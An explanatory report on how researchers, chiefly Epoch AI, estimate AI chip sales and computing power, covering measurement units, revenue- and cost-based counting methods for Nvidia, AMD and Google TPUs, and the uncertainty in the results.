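# AI chip sales and hardware performance as measures of the computing power available for AI training

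## What is counted, and in which units

An AI chip is a data-centre processor designed for machine learning, which requires enormous numbers of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, with many done at the same time. The best-known examples are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the US company Nvidia and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs. AMD, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon also design AI chips. Developers use the chips to train AI models and then to run the finished models for users (inference). Nobody publishes a full count of the world's AI chips, but researchers estimate it because the number and speed of the chips limit how much computation developers can use for training.

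### Designers, manufacturers and buyers

Most companies that design AI chips own no factories. TSMC, whose plants are mainly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. TSMC also joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor in the same package. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this memory, which is the most expensive part of the chip and was perhaps the tightest limit on output in late 2025. Google designs the architecture of its TPUs, while Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales estimates. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

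Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* for chip ownership that five companies, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips in 2023–2025. Many of the chips reach their final owner through a server manufacturer or another distributor, so Nvidia's direct customer is often not the company that will run the chip.

The link between chip supply and training is strong but indirect. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computation used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger clusters, some with more than 100,000 chips. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an Epoch AI analysis that splits the growth differently, attributing about 40% to using more chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training runs. On that split,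 two thirds of the growth came from the number and quality of chips in a run. But a developer can also enlarge a run by gathering existing chips in one place, so training compute can temporarily grow faster than the world's chip supply.

### Units

A count of chips is a poor measure of computing power, and the count itself depends on what is treated as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. He was counting dies, the individual pieces of silicon, and each Blackwell package contains two. Epoch AI counts each package as one chip, so it interprets his figure as 3 million chips.

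**Peak performance** is the highest number of operations per second that a chip can do, according to its data sheet. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. The unit is FLOP/s, for floating-point operations per second, and data sheets usually give the rate in trillions (TFLOPS). FLOP without "per second" is a number of operations, such as the total in one training run.

The rate depends on the **number format**, meaning how many bits represent each number. AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 16, 8 and sometimes 4, and each halving roughly doubles the speed. Nvidia lists its H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 1,979 TFLOPS with 16 bits and 3,958 with 8. Both figures assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. In dense operation, which doesn't use sparsity, the rates are half as high, about 990 and 1,979. Because 1,979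 is both the sparse 16-bit rate and the dense 8-bit rate, a reader who misses the footnote about sparsity can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Comparisons that mix number formats can cause larger errors. When Google launched its Ironwood TPU, it said a group of 9,216 chips could reach 42.5 exaflops (million trillion operations per second), more than 24 times the power of the supercomputer El Capitan. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics pointed out that Google had counted 8-bit operations for its own chips and 64-bit operations for El Capitan.

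**Total processing performance (TPP)** is the measure in US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all processing units on the chip. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). MacTOPS is the peak rate, in trillions per second, of the combined step "multiply two numbers and add a third". By industry convention that step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the data sheet. The Bureau uses dense rates and, where formats give different results, the highest one. For the H100 the calculation is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit rate leads to the same result, since 989.5 × 16 is also 15,832. A chip reaches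 the 4,800 threshold in the rule with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. A later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 that also stay under a limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory.

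**H100-equivalents (H100e)** express a mixed fleet as a number of H100s. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the main public database of such estimates, the conversion divides a chip's dense 8-bit rate by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* specifications give 4,614 TFLOPS at 8 bits, and 4,614 ÷ 1,979 is about 2.3. One million of these TPUs therefore count as 2.3 million H100e. The ratios for other chips follow from Epoch AI's quarterly sales table, by dividing the computing power of each entry by its number of chips:

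| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Rated power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (reduced version for China) | Nvidia | 0.15 | 400 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 | 225 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 400 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 500 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | 700 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.00 | 700 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 | 750 |
| B300 | Nvidia | 2.53 | 1,400 |

Measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), one B300 counts as much as 17 H20s. Epoch AI calls H100e an imperfect proxy because it is based on chips' specifications, and their real performance can differ. A different unit can also change how two chips compare.

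**Rated power**, or thermal design power (TDP), is roughly the highest power that a chip can draw continuously. One million H100s at 700 watts each have a combined rating of 700 megawatts. Servers, networks and cooling also need power, so Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a whole site draws about twice the rating of its chips, or 1.4 gigawatts for one million H100s. Researchers also use this ratio to estimate the number of chips at a site from its power supply. One gigawatt would be enough for about 700,000 H100s.

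### From sale to training

Most data series on AI chips start with sales, while training compute consists of the operations performed during a training run. Before a sold chip can perform those operations, it must be delivered, installed, made available to a developer and assigned to training. Some computing power is lost or delayed at each step.

Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, but its evidence varies by chip designer. It derives Nvidia's figures from revenue and Google's from what Broadcom reports. Nvidia's and Broadcom's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI converts them by spreading sales evenly over each financial quarter. This places some chips slightly too early or too late when sales are rising or falling.

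A delivered chip needs a building, cooling and electricity before it can be used, and without enough power it stays in a warehouse. In a study of Nvidia chips sold up to the end of 2024, Epoch AI assumed three months between sale and first operation. Assuming one or six months instead left the estimated growth rate almost unchanged, at 2.3- to 2.4-fold a year, but moved the estimated total computing power for early 2025 between 3 × 10²¹ and 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The total changes because a stock that grows 2.3-fold a year was about a fifth smaller three months ago and about a third smaller six months ago.

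Chips also fail or are retired. The same study assumed an average life of five years, a compromise between two failure records. In a cluster of 18,688 older Nvidia GPUs, each GPU ran for an average of 2.9 years between failures, while Meta's record from training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s implies about nine years. Assuming a life of three or nine years instead made little difference to the result, because recent purchases outweigh old ones. *AI Chip Sales* leaves out retirements for that reason, though the omission would matter more if sales stopped growing.

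The owner and the user of an installed chip are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), while Google rents out much of its own or gives it to parts of the business other than its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI often has to infer their computing power from electricity supply and spending. It considers its estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta especially uncertain.

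A developer divides its chips between research experiments, training and inference, and the estimates in *AI Chip Users* combine all three uses. For Nvidia's V100 and later leading chips, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. After that, a chip may still run models for users, and it is still counted in the stock.

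*Used for training to operations performed.* Chips do not reach their peak rate on real work. The share they do reach is called utilisation, and it enters the last calculation:

training compute = number of chips × peak performance × utilisation × seconds.

If a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the run performs 100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 million operations, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At peak performance, it would perform 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An error in the assumed utilisation or the number of chips changes the result by the same proportion.

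### Quarterly sales and cumulative stock

Published growth rates refer either to the computing power sold each quarter or to the total sold so far. The two rates can differ greatly, as they do for the H100 and its successor, the H200. The sales below are Epoch AI's median estimates, and the stock is their running total since the first H100s in the third quarter of 2022.

| Quarter | Sold in the quarter | Cumulative stock |
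|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | 422,000 | 928,000 |
| Q1 2024 | 551,000 | 1,478,000 |
| Q2 2024 | 649,000 | 2,127,000 |
| Q3 2024 | 791,000 | 2,918,000 |
| Q4 2024 | 681,000 | 3,600,000 |

Quarterly sales and the total stock of AI chips grew at very different rates in 2024, and confusing the two would give a badly wrong picture of the year. Over the whole year, quarterly sales rose 1.6-fold and the stock rose 3.9-fold. In the last quarter, the stock grew by 23% even though sales fell by 14%.

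The growth rates of chip sales and of the total stock of chips converge only after sales have grown steadily for a long time. If sales start at *a* and multiply by *g* every quarter, the stock after *n* quarters is *a*(*g*ⁿ − 1)/(*g* − 1), and its quarterly growth factor starts well above *g* and gradually falls toward *g*. When sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing for a while at a rate closer to the old one.

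The label on a growth figure does not always show whether it measures quarterly additions or the total stock. Epoch AI presents its figure of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 as growth in total available computing capacity, although it fitted the trend to quarterly sales. Its newer figure of 2.5-fold a year since 2024 also measures quarterly additions, while the 2.3-fold growth in the Nvidia study is growth in the stock.

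### Who keeps the count

Chip makers publish their revenue but rarely how many units they sell, with a few exceptions. Besides the Blackwell figure, Huang gave a total of 4 million GPUs for the preceding Hopper generation, excluding sales to China. Amazon has disclosed a volume for its Trainium2, and Cambricon reported in its 2025 annual report how many units it made and sold across all its products. All other unit counts have to be worked out from prices, production costs, and reports by analysts and the press.

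Epoch AI built its database of AI chip sales because public data on AI computing capacity is fragmented and incomplete, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The sales data start in 2022 for Nvidia, around the start of 2023 for Google and in 2024 for most others, and they exclude gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars. In most of the 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI has most confidence in its estimates for Nvidia and least in those for Amazon. It also maintains a database of more than 180 chips, compiled from data sheets, and a database of chip imports, compiled from customs and production data.

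Analyst firms such as SemiAnalysis and Omdia and banks such as HSBC estimate prices, shipments and customers' purchases. Epoch AI draws on their work, and for Huawei it combines analysts' counts directly, so agreement between its Huawei series and those counts is weak evidence that either is right.

Think tanks mostly apply the counts to policy. In late 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) used them to argue that the H200, a Hopper chip, would remain useful for advanced AI work because Hopper chips then provided just over half as much installed computing power as Blackwell chips. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines the 2026 export rule and its limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. Official bodies hold some of the most direct evidence. Customs agencies record shipments across borders, and under the 2026 rule a company seeking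 case-by-case review must tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States.

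## Company accounts: Nvidia and AMD sales worked out from revenue

For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI works out the number of chips sold from quarterly revenue:

chips sold = data-centre revenue × share earned from AI chips × share of each chip model ÷ average selling price.

The average selling price is a company's revenue per chip across all customers and contracts. Neither company publishes it, so Epoch AI estimates it from press reports and analysts' figures. Nvidia's revenue is known almost exactly, and most of the uncertainty is in the price, but AMD's revenue from AI chips also has to be estimated.

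### Nvidia, step by step

Nvidia's quarter to 26 October 2025 is a good example because the company still reported chips and networking separately, and its own unit counts end in the same month. Nvidia (2025) reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter. This category includes all of its main AI chips and excludes gaming GPUs and chips for cars.

Nvidia's data center revenue also includes networking, the cables and switches that connect chips into a cluster. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* lists $43.0 billion for what Nvidia calls compute and $8.2 billion for networking. Epoch AI counts only the compute revenue. Some of that comes from software and Nvidia's own cloud service (about $2 billion out of roughly $100 billion in 2024), so Epoch AI treats 95–99% of it as hardware revenue. At 97%, hardware revenue for the quarter is $41.7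 billion.

This sum then has to be split among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives usually comment on the mix when they present the results. VectorShift, in a summary of the November 2025 call, puts Hopper revenue at about $2 billion and revenue from the H20, the reduced version for China, at about $50 million. That leaves about $39.7 billion for Blackwell. Epoch AI attributes roughly two thirds of Blackwell sales in that quarter to the B300 and the rest to the older B200. Dividing by the middle of its price range for each model gives about a million chips:

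| Model | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $2.0 billion | $25,600 | 78,000 |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $37,200 | 355,000 |
| B300 | $26.5 billion | $43,200 | 613,000 |

Nvidia's disclosures of how its revenue splits between chips vary in precision. It reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025 and said Blackwell made up "nearly 70%" of compute revenue in the next quarter. Two years earlier, it had said only that H100 revenue was "much higher" than A100 revenue. Epoch AI uses judgement to fill such gaps. It also groups the H200 with the H100 and assumes no sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU, so it counts any L40 revenue as H100 sales.

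The last step is to reassign the chips from financial to calendar quarters. Nvidia's quarters end on the last Sunday of January, April, July and October. Epoch AI splits each quarter's chips according to how many of its days fall in each calendar quarter. Of the 91 days in the October 2025 quarter, 65 fell by the end of September, so about 71% of the chips count toward the third calendar quarter and 29% toward the fourth. Our World in Data (2026) instead dates each revenue figure by the end of the financial quarter.

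Comparing revenue between quarters can mislead when the quarters differ in length. Nvidia's quarter to January 2027 has an extra week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The company's revenue forecast of $130 billion for that quarter is 12% above the quarter before, but only about 4% higher per week.

### Chip prices and server prices

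Published prices for the same Nvidia chip can differ by $10,000, often because one price covers the chip alone and another covers a share of a complete server. In May 2023, the analyst firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight H100s in a server cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each. The whole server cost about $270,000, or $34,000 per GPU.

The right price per GPU depends on who builds the server. Nvidia earns only the price of the chips when it sells GPUs to a manufacturer such as Dell, but it earns more per GPU when it sells the finished server. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that Nvidia's own H100 servers brought in about 20% of its data-centre revenue. Parts other than GPUs made up about 28% of the server price above, so they would have accounted for roughly 6% of that revenue, though Nvidia books some of them under networking. Epoch AI sets its price ranges wide enough to cover server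 sales instead of modelling them separately, and it also raised the Hopper range for 2024 and 2025.

The problem is bigger for Blackwell. Nvidia's customers mostly buy these chips in the NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and a lot of networking equipment. SemiAnalysis put the price of a B200 rack at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Nvidia counts part of the rack price as networking revenue. Epoch AI uses 18% as a rough upper bound for that part, because networking made up 18% of Nvidia's total data-centre revenue in the quarter it looked at. Subtracting 18% from SemiAnalysis's figures leaves $36,000–40,000 per GPU.

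Epoch AI considered a price of $35,000–40,000 reasonable, then widened the range to $33,000–42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". For the B300, which has about 100 gigabytes more memory, it added a 10–20% premium and arrived at $38,000–49,000.

### Checks against Nvidia's own counts

Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave the only company-wide unit counts for these generations. He said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion through October 2025, excluding China. That is an average of $25,000 per chip.

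Epoch AI's revenue split, however, assigns Hopper a total of about $126 billion in compute revenue. At an average of $30,000 per chip, this would be 4.2 million chips, close to Huang's count. At the $25,000 implied by his figures, it would be 5 million, which he is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million.

Huang may have rounded the $100 billion heavily, or some of the $126 billion may not have come from Hopper chips. Epoch AI considers server parts, software, L40s and mistakes in the split between generations as possible explanations. L40s can explain only a little of the $26 billion difference, since one analyst forecast their 2023 sales at $2–3 billion. Epoch AI leaves the difference unresolved, and its full model estimates Hopper sales at 4.3 million chips.

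That is within 8% of Huang's figure, but the match is weaker evidence for the method than an independent test would be, because Epoch AI chose its prices partly based on that figure. Reports from late 2024 put the price of an H100 at $20,000–25,000, which would have implied 5 to 6.3 million chips from $126 billion of revenue. Epoch AI used higher prices for 2024 and 2025.

Blackwell is a better test of the model, because Epoch AI did not adjust its prices to match the disclosure. The model gives 2.54 million chips through October 2025 (1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s). The small print on Huang's slide confirms that his 6 million Blackwell GPUs were dies. Each package contains two dies, so his figure corresponds to 3 million packages, and the model's estimate is about 15% too low. Rounding can't explain the gap, because 2.54 million packages contain only 5.1 million dies.

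The assumed price is a likely cause of the difference. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges, its Blackwell count corresponds to about $100 billion of revenue, or $39,400 per chip. If the same revenue came from 3 million chips, Nvidia earned about $33,400 per chip. This would fit HSBC's estimate of $30,000–35,000 per GPU for the GB200, which combines two B200s and a CPU but excludes the rest of the rack. Customers may also have bought more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than Epoch AI assumed.

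A wrong split of revenue between chip generations could also explain part of the gap. The model overcounts Hopper chips by about 300,000, worth around $9 billion. Assigning that revenue to Blackwell instead would add about 230,000 Blackwell chips, half of what is missing.

For the two generations together, the model's estimate is 6.84 million chips, about 2% below Huang's figure of 7 million. Its estimate of their total computing power is about 7% too low. This error is larger because the model undercounts Blackwell chips and overcounts Hopper chips, and each Blackwell chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents (H100e).

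### AMD

AMD sells AI chips under the name Instinct and server CPUs under the name EPYC, and it reports the revenue from both as one data-centre figure. The CPUs are a large business, so the first task is to estimate how much of the total came from Instinct. Two statements by AMD anchor the estimate for 2024: Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion over the year, and revenue from the MI300 series passed $1 billion in a quarter for the first time in the second quarter. Epoch AI drew a path through these points and extended it into 2025 with wider ranges:

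| Quarter | AMD data-centre revenue | Estimated Instinct share | Instinct revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.34 billion | 30% | $0.7 billion |
| Q2 2024 | $2.83 billion | 36% | just over $1 billion |
| Q3 2024 | $3.55 billion | 42% | $1.5 billion |
| Q4 2024 | $3.86 billion | 47% | $1.8 billion |
| Q1 2025 | $3.67 billion | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $3.24 billion | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3 billion |
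| Q3 2025 | $4.34 billion | 40–53% | $1.7–2.4 billion |

AMD gave a figure only for the second quarter of 2024, so estimates for later quarters rest on indirect evidence. In the first half of 2025, demand for the new MI325X was weak, and US export controls blocked a version made for China, which led to a charge of $800 million. Epoch AI concluded that the Instinct share had fallen. It then assumed a recovery in the third quarter, when AMD introduced the MI350 series and said that sales had "ramped really nicely". Epoch AI gives a share for that quarter of 35–50% in its text and 40–53% in its table, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

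Uncertainty about prices widens the range further. Epoch AI assumes $10,000–15,000 for the MI300X and $22,000–25,000 for the MI350X. Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000 per MI300X. For the MI300A, Epoch AI estimates $6,000–7,500 per chip from the cost of El Capitan, a US supercomputer built under a public contract with about 44,500 of these chips.

The number of chips estimated from AMD's revenue depends on the mix of models sold, because their prices differ so much. One billion dollars buys about 80,000 MI300Xs at $12,500 each but only about 43,000 MI350Xs at $23,500. AMD doesn't disclose the mix either, so Epoch AI infers it from launch dates, known deliveries and the company's remarks.

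If all $5 billion of AMD's 2024 AI chip revenue had come from the MI300X, it would have sold between 333,000 and 500,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold around 2.7 million H100s and H200s that year, so even a large error in the estimate of AMD's sales would change the combined total only moderately.

### From uncertain inputs to a 90% interval

Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation to turn its ranges into a 90% interval. In each of many rounds, the computer draws a random value for every uncertain input, such as the Instinct share, the mix of models and the price of each one, and calculates the number of chips from those values. The median result is the estimate, and the interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results.

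AMD's second quarter of 2025 illustrates this in simplified form. Suppose that all chips sold were MI325Xs, and that revenue and price are independent, with any revenue between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion equally likely and any price between $10,000 and $20,000 equally likely. The lowest revenue and highest price give 40,000 chips, while the highest revenue and lowest price give 130,000. Two such extremes are unlikely to occur together, so the 90% interval is narrower, from about 48,000 to 107,000 chips, with a median of 70,000.

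The narrowing depends on the assumption that the errors are independent, which matters most for running totals. If the price estimate is wrong by a different amount each quarter, the errors partly cancel when the quarters are added up. But if Epoch AI has misjudged how much revenue Nvidia earns from complete servers, every quarter is off in the same direction, so the errors do not cancel. A simulation that drew a new price error for each quarter would then make the total look more certain than it is. The input ranges are also judgements, as the widened B200 range shows, and running more simulations does not improve them.

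Nvidia's estimated chip count depends most on the assumed price. For the October 2025 quarter, raising the hardware share from 95% to 99% raises the count by 4%. Assuming that the B300 brought in half of Blackwell revenue instead of two thirds changes the Blackwell count by about 3%. The top of the B300 price range is 29% above the bottom, so the B300 count is 29% higher at the lowest price than at the highest. The revenue split between models affects the count for a single model more than the total.

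For AMD, the main source of uncertainty in the sales estimate changes from quarter to quarter. In the second quarter of 2025, the price of the MI325X was uncertain by a factor of two and Instinct revenue by a factor of 1.6. A quarter later, the price range for AMD's new top model, the MI355X, was fairly narrow at $25,000–30,000, and the larger uncertainty was how revenue was split between GPUs and CPUs.

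### Nvidia's revenue up to October 2026

Nvidia's revenue has grown so fast that Huang's unit counts now cover less than half of the company's data-centre revenue since February 2022. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ended 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Data-centre revenue in the four quarters since the counts ended totals about $334 billion, compared with $309 billion in the 15 quarters from February 2022 to October 2025.

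In its May 2026 results, Nvidia switched from dividing this revenue into compute and networking to dividing it between two groups of customers. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. "ACIE", which stands for AI clouds, industrial and enterprise, covers the rest. The company gave the old split one more time, with $60.4 billion for compute and $14.8 billion for networking. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), it offered these numbers to analysts "for your models".

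For the following quarter, Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* divides data-centre revenue only by customer. A separate table has a "Compute & Networking" line but does not split the two. Outsiders could still work out the split because Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that networking revenue had grown by 18% from the previous quarter, which puts networking at about $17.5 billion and compute at $71.6 billion. For the October quarter, AlphaSense's earnings-call summary, *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, and Tom's Hardware both report revenue for the two customer groups but not for networking. This section's table combines data-centre revenue from Nvidia's quarterly series and its latest release with these networking figures; the networking figure for January 2026 comes from SiliconANGLE (2026).

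| Quarter ended | Data-centre revenue | Networking | Networking share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $8.2 billion | 16% |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | $11.0 billion | 18% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $14.8 billion | 20% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | about $17.5 billion | 20% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | – | – |

Without a networking figure, the method has to assume networking's share of revenue. If that share was between 18% and 24% in the October 2026 quarter, compute revenue was between $82 billion and $88 billion. This adds about 8% of uncertainty, which is less than the uncertainty about prices. Using an outdated share would cause a larger error. Networking was only 11% of data-centre revenue in the financial year to January 2025, and an analyst who still used that share would count about 11% more chips than one who used 20%.

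The customer groups can't replace the old split, because both groups buy chips and networking equipment. They are also unstable. In August 2026, Nvidia moved one company from ACIE to Hyperscale and revised the earlier quarters. This raised Hyperscale revenue for the quarter to January 2026 from the $33.8 billion reported in May to $42.2 billion. Total data-centre revenue stayed the same, so the change doesn't affect estimates of total chip sales, but it would distort any estimate of who bought the chips.

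Nvidia's commentary still allows its revenue to be split by chip generation. The newest generation, Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in the October quarter, its first quarter of production shipments. The price per chip is much less clear. In August, Nvidia wrote that a planned site for OpenAI in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million of its GPUs per generation, worth $150–200 billion in revenue. This comes to $100,000–133,000 per GPU, but that figure includes networking, CPUs and anything else Nvidia would sell to the site. At that rate, $20 billion corresponds to 150,000–200,000 Rubin GPUs, compared with more than 460,000 at the B300's price of about $43,000.

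The rest of the quarter's revenue came mostly from Blackwell. Subtracting Rubin, 20% for networking and the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that AlphaSense says went to China leaves about $68 billion. Dividing this by Epoch AI's price range for the B300 gives 1.4 to 1.8 million chips, compared with roughly a million Blackwell chips a year earlier.

Electricity provides a rough check. In the August call, Nvidia put its revenue opportunity per gigawatt of data-centre capacity at about $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Rubin. At the Blackwell rate, the $88 billion that did not come from Rubin would equip 3.5 gigawatts. If a site draws about twice the B300's rated 1,400 watts for each chip, that is enough for 1.25 million chips. This estimate should be somewhat low, because the revenue figure assumes that customers buy all the equipment they can from Nvidia.

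Nvidia's revenue is also becoming harder to convert into a number of GPUs, because the company's product range is broadening. The price that Epoch AI uses for a B200 already includes its share of a CPU, but a CPU sold on its own adds revenue without adding a GPU. Revenue from Nvidia's Grace CPU exceeded $5 billion in the year to July 2026, about 2% of data-centre revenue, and the company expects its total CPU revenue to more than double in the next financial year. It has also begun to sell systems with inference chips from Groq, and it will receive a share of some cloud companies' rental income. If Epoch AI left all this in compute revenue, it would count too many GPUs.

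Higher prices would have the same effect. Nvidia plans to raise prices in the financial year that begins in early 2027 because memory has become much more expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has not disclosed the size of the increase. If prices rise by 10% and an analyst still uses the old ones, the estimate will be 10% higher than the number of chips Nvidia sold.

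## Production costs and analysts' counts: the chips of Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon

Google, Amazon and Huawei do not report chip revenue that an outsider could divide by a price to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI therefore estimates Google's chips from a supplier's revenue, Amazon's from a single company statement and Huawei's from analysts' counts. For Cambricon, it can start from published unit totals.

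### Google's TPU

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which reports its revenue from AI chips every quarter. The calculation is

TPUs = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × share from custom chips × Google's share ÷ price per TPU.

According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's AI chip revenue, including networking chips, was almost exactly $20 billion in its 2025 financial year, which ended on 2 November. Broadcom's management said custom chips made up 65% of this revenue in one quarter, and applying that share to the whole year gives $13 billion. If Google accounted for about 90% of that, it spent about $11.7 billion on TPUs.

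Broadcom doesn't disclose Google's share of its custom-chip revenue, but it can be estimated for 2024. Broadcom's other main custom-chip customer that year was Meta, which had to disclose its spending of $987 million because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting this from the total leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. Google's capital spending rose by about 75% in 2025, and if its TPU purchases grew at the same rate, they reached $12–13 billion. Analysts' models give $11–13 billion.

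Google's price per chip is also secret, so Epoch AI builds it up from the cost of production, which has four parts:

- **The logic die**, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. Its cost is the price of a silicon wafer divided by the number of working dies cut from it. If a $17,500 wafer yields 50 working dies, each costs $350.
- **High-bandwidth memory (HBM)**, priced per gigabyte.
- **Advanced packaging**, in which TSMC joins the die and the memory.
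- **Assembly**, including the circuit board, power supply parts and testing.

The price of a chip includes Broadcom's margin as well as the production cost. A gross margin is a share of the selling price, so the price is the cost divided by one minus the margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to produce sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. Epoch AI considers margins of 50–65% plausible, which would put the price between $2,000 and $2,860. Its evidence is mostly indirect. The bank UBS estimated 55%, and on a 2026 earnings call Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, firmly rejected an analyst's suggestion of 45–50%.

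The resulting prices differ widely between TPU versions. The last column gives each chip's computing power in H100e, derived from Epoch AI's January 2026 sales data.

| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | 0.20 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | 0.46 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | 0.93 |
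| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | 2.33 |

Most of the TPUs Google bought in 2025 were v6e. Based on the mix of TPU versions in the January 2026 data, the average price was about $4,400. At that price, $11.7 billion buys about 2.7 million chips.

The mix of TPU versions is the least documented input. Google and Broadcom publish almost nothing about it, so Epoch AI relies on launch dates, industry reports and conversations with experts. These sources describe production switching quickly from one version to the next, with little overlap, although training chips are made alongside cheaper inference chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI assumed faster switches and lowered its range for Broadcom's margin. According to its changelog, the estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their total computing power rose by 36%.

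The table shows why the two figures moved so differently. One billion dollars buys 370,000 v5e chips or 244,000 v6e chips, but the v6e chips have three times the total computing power. The same sum buys only 83,000 v7 chips, about a third of the v6e number, yet their total computing power is just 15% lower than that of the v6e chips. A mistake about when the v7 replaced the v6e would therefore distort the chip count much more than the computing power.

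Some outside evidence supports Epoch AI's cost model. A semiconductor research firm's prices for the v5e, v5p and v6e are close to Epoch AI's. For the v7, the same firm estimated $8,000, a third below Epoch AI's median, while The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000. When US export restrictions left Nvidia with unsold H20s in April 2025, it wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory, which companies record at production cost. Epoch AI divided that amount by the H20's production cost, estimated with a similar model, and got 600,000–700,000 chips, the same range as independent reports.

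### TPU sales in 2026

Epoch AI estimated in November that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before. Their total computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100e, because Google had moved to more powerful chips. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's January data list about 780,000 TPUs, totaling 0.8 million H100e. So the number of chips barely changed over the year, while their computing power grew 2.5-fold.

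Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third financial quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Epoch AI assumed that 60% of the previous quarter's AI chip revenue came from custom chips, and that Google accounted for 85% of that custom-chip revenue. If those shares still held in the third quarter, Google's TPUs would account for $8.5 billion. If the 800,000 chips also belong to the third quarter, they cost about $10,600 each, a little less than the modelled price of a v7.

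But Google's share is getting harder to estimate. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first chip during that quarter. If Google's share was 75% instead of 85%, the TPU count would be 12% lower.

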